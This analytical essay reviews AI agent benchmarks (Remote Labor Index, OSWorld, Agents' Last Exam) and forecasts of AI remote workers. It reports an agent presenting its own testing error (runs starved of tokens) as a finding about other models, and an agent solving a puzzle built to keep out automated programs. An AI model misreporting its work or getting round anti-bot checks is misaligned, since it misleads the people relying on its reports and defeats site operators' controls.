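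Working through code also requires that someone has built an interface to the program. Jia and colleagues could not offer tools for GIMP or Thunderbird because of the versions installed. An accessibility tree contains only what the application's developers chose to expose, so it may have no entries for a drawing canvas. Every desktop program has a screen, but a set of commands takes work to build, and Zhou and colleagues found that it may leave out most of what a task needs.

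Sometimes a single form requires both code and the screen. In one *WeaveBench* task, an agent had to request an insurance quote on a web page that asked for a name in Chinese characters. The agent's typing tool dropped the characters and pasting them failed, so the agent entered them with a shell command. It then came to a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs and solved it by dragging the missing piece into place with the mouse.

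## Whether benchmark skill carries over to paid work and matches the forecasts

Paid projects are a better test than OSWorld of Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker", because a client who pays for a floor plan doesn't care whether it was drawn with a mouse or a script. For the same reason, they reveal less about skill with a screen. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects. In October 2025 the best agent did acceptable work on six of them. By November 2026 the best score was equivalent to about 99 projects.

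### Freelance projects, judged as a client would

Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The jobs include 3D product design, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633.

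In the Remote Labor Index (RLI), agents may use any tools. Three people compare an agent's work with the professional's, and a majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because almost everything failed. Two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about as often:

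0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94

Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex, so higher scores may depend more on who is judging.

The best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 2.1%, although it had scored 61.4% on OSWorld the month before. Claude had access to a computer and was fairly skilled at using one, but it still failed nearly every project. This counts heavily against the strong form of the access argument. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. Some videos lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. A better harness might catch empty files, but it wouldn't bring childlike drawings up to a professional standard.

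The results are weak evidence about which interface suits agents better. GPT-5 completed four projects from the command line and two using the screen, a difference that could easily be chance.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported the index creators' results for newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. The previous best was 4.17%.

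The set-up had improved as well. Agents now had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found this critic especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic adds no new access to the computer, so any gain from it is ability that the harness releases. But the published scores don't separate the effect of the harness from that of the models.

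In November 2026 Anthropic reported another large rise, which looks very different from the same models' results on the latest version of OSWorld 2.0:

| Model | Remote Labor Index | OSWorld 2.1, partial score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 83.5% |

Fable 5.2 is only two points ahead of Opus 5.5 on the computer-use test but completes almost twice as many freelance projects. Astra has the lowest computer-use score of the four, yet it does slightly better than Fable 5.1 on the projects. Partial scores near the top of the scale leave little room for differences, and four models are a small sample. Still, greater skill at using a computer is unlikely to be the main reason Fable 5.2 did so much better on paid work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers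 the RLI gain enough by itself to show that the model can do previously impossible work, while noting that some other benchmarks barely moved.

On OSWorld 2.0, agents did worst on the tasks that took people longest. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern on the RLI, where success rates are flat or rise slightly with the hours a professional needed. Models can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's time-horizon formula therefore fits the RLI poorly. In freelance work, gaps in particular skills seem to affect agents' success more than the length of the job does.

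### Specialist work in 55 fields

The RLI includes a lot of design and media work. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the economy, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including finance, health and manufacturing. Outside experts submitted 960 of the tasks, based on projects they had already completed, and the researchers commissioned the rest. Agents can use both the screen and the command line.

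Scripts do most of the grading by comparing the agent's files with a hidden reference. Many tasks have a condition the work must meet before it earns any points. For example, an agent scores zero if its instructions for a cutting machine would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the rest of the work is.

Sun and colleagues divided the public tasks into three tiers. These are the shares of tasks that some of the tested systems fully completed:

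| Harness and model | Easiest tier (67 tasks) | One or more per field (55 tasks) | Hardest tier (38 tasks) | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.9% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 20.4% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 12.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

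In the hardest tier, a score of 2.6% means one task completed. The tiers seem to be based on how well agents performed at the time, so low scores in the hardest tier are partly true by definition. The easiest tier is more informative, because even the best system failed more than 60% of its tasks.

Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but agents mostly wrote scripts instead of using it. Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge of the field rather than a lack of skill in carrying out the work.

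That challenges the access argument's premise that models already have most of the knowledge that remote office work requires. A defender could reply that most office workers couldn't analyse brain scans or design a mould for plastic parts either. Agents may also choose a script over the proper program out of habit rather than from a lack of knowledge. But agents also struggle with more ordinary work. Snorkel AI, which helps run the benchmark's leaderboard, also lists results for MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets. The best system listed, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, passed 15.8% of them.

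Sun and colleagues estimate that the choice of model affects scores about three times as much as the choice among good harnesses. The harness can still matter a lot for a particular model. Opus 4.7, for example, completed about 50% more tasks in Cursor than in Claude Code.

Scores have since risen. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the leaderboard for a revised set of 122 tasks, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. It doesn't break scores down by difficulty, so it is unclear whether they rose on the hardest tier. Part of the rise comes from the revision, since the earlier leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, lists Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and Astra at 34.2%. Both are still well above the 24.0% that GPT-5.5 scored a few months before.

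*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues against choosing fields from a list of occupations, because AI's economic impact is concentrated in a few of them. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to track where AI is most valuable, but a claim about a general remote worker has to hold across many kinds of work.

### Agents in everyday use

There are few public figures on how often desktop agents finish customers' work without help. The closest substitutes are an employer's trial on its own work, a vendor's test on live websites, and prices from benchmark runs.

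*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff's jobs. On tasks such as graphic design and planning research, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the standards the organisation applies to employees, but a manager would still have rejected every output or asked for changes. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

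Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task. Dropping tasks that agents can do makes the remaining results look worse, but an employer would notice progress in the same way. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard for employees.

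Agents do better on short web tasks. Browser Use, which makes software for web agents, reports in *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* that Claude Fable 5 passed 80 of 100 tasks on live websites, taking about seven minutes each. GPT-5.5 passed 68. When it failed, it had often left part of the task undone. Fable completed 23 of the 32 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed. Fable's mistakes included choosing the wrong fact and giving answers that its evidence didn't fully support. Its run cost $580.87, or about $7.26 per task passed.

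The longer professional tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* cost more. On the earlier leaderboard, Opus 5.5 and Astra each cost between $20 and $25 per passed task, while GPT-6 Sol cost less than $7 and passed only slightly fewer tasks than Astra. These prices are low compared with professional wages, but they don't include the time someone spends checking which tasks passed.

Skill also carries over unevenly between operating systems. In *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of long tasks on several platforms, all three leading models outperformed people on Linux, the operating system OSWorld uses. The best results were 25.6 points below the human score on macOS and 33.5 points below it on iPhones and iPads. An office worker who switches systems needs some time to adjust but seldom loses this much ability. This suggests that agents have learned partly from practice on particular systems, as the sceptics expected,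 although less mature harnesses for Apple's systems could also contribute to the gap.

The freelance market offers only indirect evidence. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Clients are evidently still paying people for work that involves AI, but these findings don't show how many other jobs they no longer post.

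### Unclear requests, permissions and the cost of checking

Benchmarks remove several difficulties of real jobs before the agent starts. Mazeika and colleagues made sure each brief and its files contained enough information to complete the project, and left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. *Agents' Last Exam* likewise required experts to specify the inputs, the software and the expected result.

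Ordinary requests are vaguer. "Make this look like our other charts" refers to a style that may not be written down anywhere. When Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics, the model produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one. GPT-5 became noticeably more consistent on OSWorld when researchers spelled out what the checker required, so unclear requests probably cause some failures at work. But working out what a client means is part of a remote worker's job, and someone else has to do that part if an agent needs a complete specification.

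Permissions are another obstacle. In a simulated bank in *OS-Omni*, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel task, an agent made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left another out. An employer who knows about such mistakes will want to approve payments, and each approval interrupts the person whose time the agent was supposed to save. If the employer withholds a password or access to a folder, the agent may be unable to finish, and a better screen reader or mouse tool wouldn't fix that lack of access.

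Then someone has to check the result. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do professional work, notes that the effort of describing, checking and revising a task reduces an agent's value. It also cites research in which agents with similar accuracy needed different amounts of human checking to be reliable enough for the same use.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a client tries an agent first and pays a person the full price *H* if the agent fails. The agent costs *a*, checking its work costs *c*, and its chance of success is *p*. Using the agent saves money on average only if

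a + c + (1 − p)H < H, or a + c < pH

If an agent succeeds 2.5% of the time on a $200 project, running it and checking its work must cost less than $5 to save money. At a 41.3% success rate, the limit is about $83. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, though most projects didn't reach the cap. The calculation undervalues agents in one respect, because a person can often repair a flawed draft for less than the price of starting over. It also assumes the client can recognise a failure.

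Checking agents' work may become harder as agents improve. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate for older models matched that of human evaluators. For newer models, the judge's automation rates were much higher than the human evaluators' rates, at 17.9% against 6.25% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be used to track progress, but a client couldn't rely on it to decide which work to accept.

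In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, and agents still find that kind of computer use difficult. A human evaluator can do it, but the RLI's evaluators also had the professional's finished version to compare the work with, which a real client doesn't have.

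### How the forecasts did

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, forecast a score of 65% on OSWorld for August 2025. The best result that month was CoAct-1's 60.76%. Agent S3 passed 65% in early October, about two months later than forecast, by choosing among ten attempts.

The scenario also forecast that a publicly available agent would reach 80% in April 2026. H Company's Holo3 scored 80.4% that month, although it is a small specialised model, not the kind of agent the forecast was about. General models reached that level soon after. Hacker News' *System Card*, a discussion of Claude Fable 5's release in June, lists the model's score as 85.0%.

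The accuracy of those forecasts favours people who expected rapid progress over those who expected computer use to stall. It doesn't explain why progress was rapid, and most of the rise came with new models rather than new access. The skill they predicted also turned out to be narrower than a remote worker's. When agents reached 80% on OSWorld, the best published automation rate on the RLI was still 4.17%, or ten projects out of 240.

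Aschenbrenner's forecast of a remote worker is still open, since his longest estimate for the missing piece runs to June 2027. The forecast looked badly wrong in October 2025, but a rise in RLI scores from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months makes his timing much more plausible. Anthropic also says Fable 5.2 can run loosely defined engineering work for days. However, the RLI leaves out dealing with clients and colleagues, which a drop-in worker would do every day, and Fable 5.2 didn't meet Epoch AI's standard for employees. If such a worker arrives on time, that would support his date more than his explanation, since agents with a computer needed several further generations of models to get this far.

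Sholto Douglas's one-year predictions from May 2025 were more modest. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 completed about 93% of tasks on real websites, which suggests he was right that agents would book flights, at least up to the point of payment. His prediction about Photoshop effects is harder to score, but *Agents' Last Exam* treats applying a single colour filter in a video editor as too small a task to include.

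Douglas's caution about trusting an agent with a whole tax return looks justified so far. The best model passes 25.1% of Snorkel AI's test of financial work, which, like a tax return, requires gathering evidence and following rules. That result is closer to Patel's fear that each kind of office work would need its own training, but it doesn't show whether the models lack the ability or only the practice.

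The sceptics' longest forecasts, Erdil's date of around 2045 and Karpathy's estimate of about a decade, can't be scored yet. Both are consistent with an agent that fails most freelance projects, but both allowed for much slower progress than the following year brought. These results don't test Patel's main claim, that models don't learn on the job as people do, because an agent starts every RLI project with no memory of the previous one.
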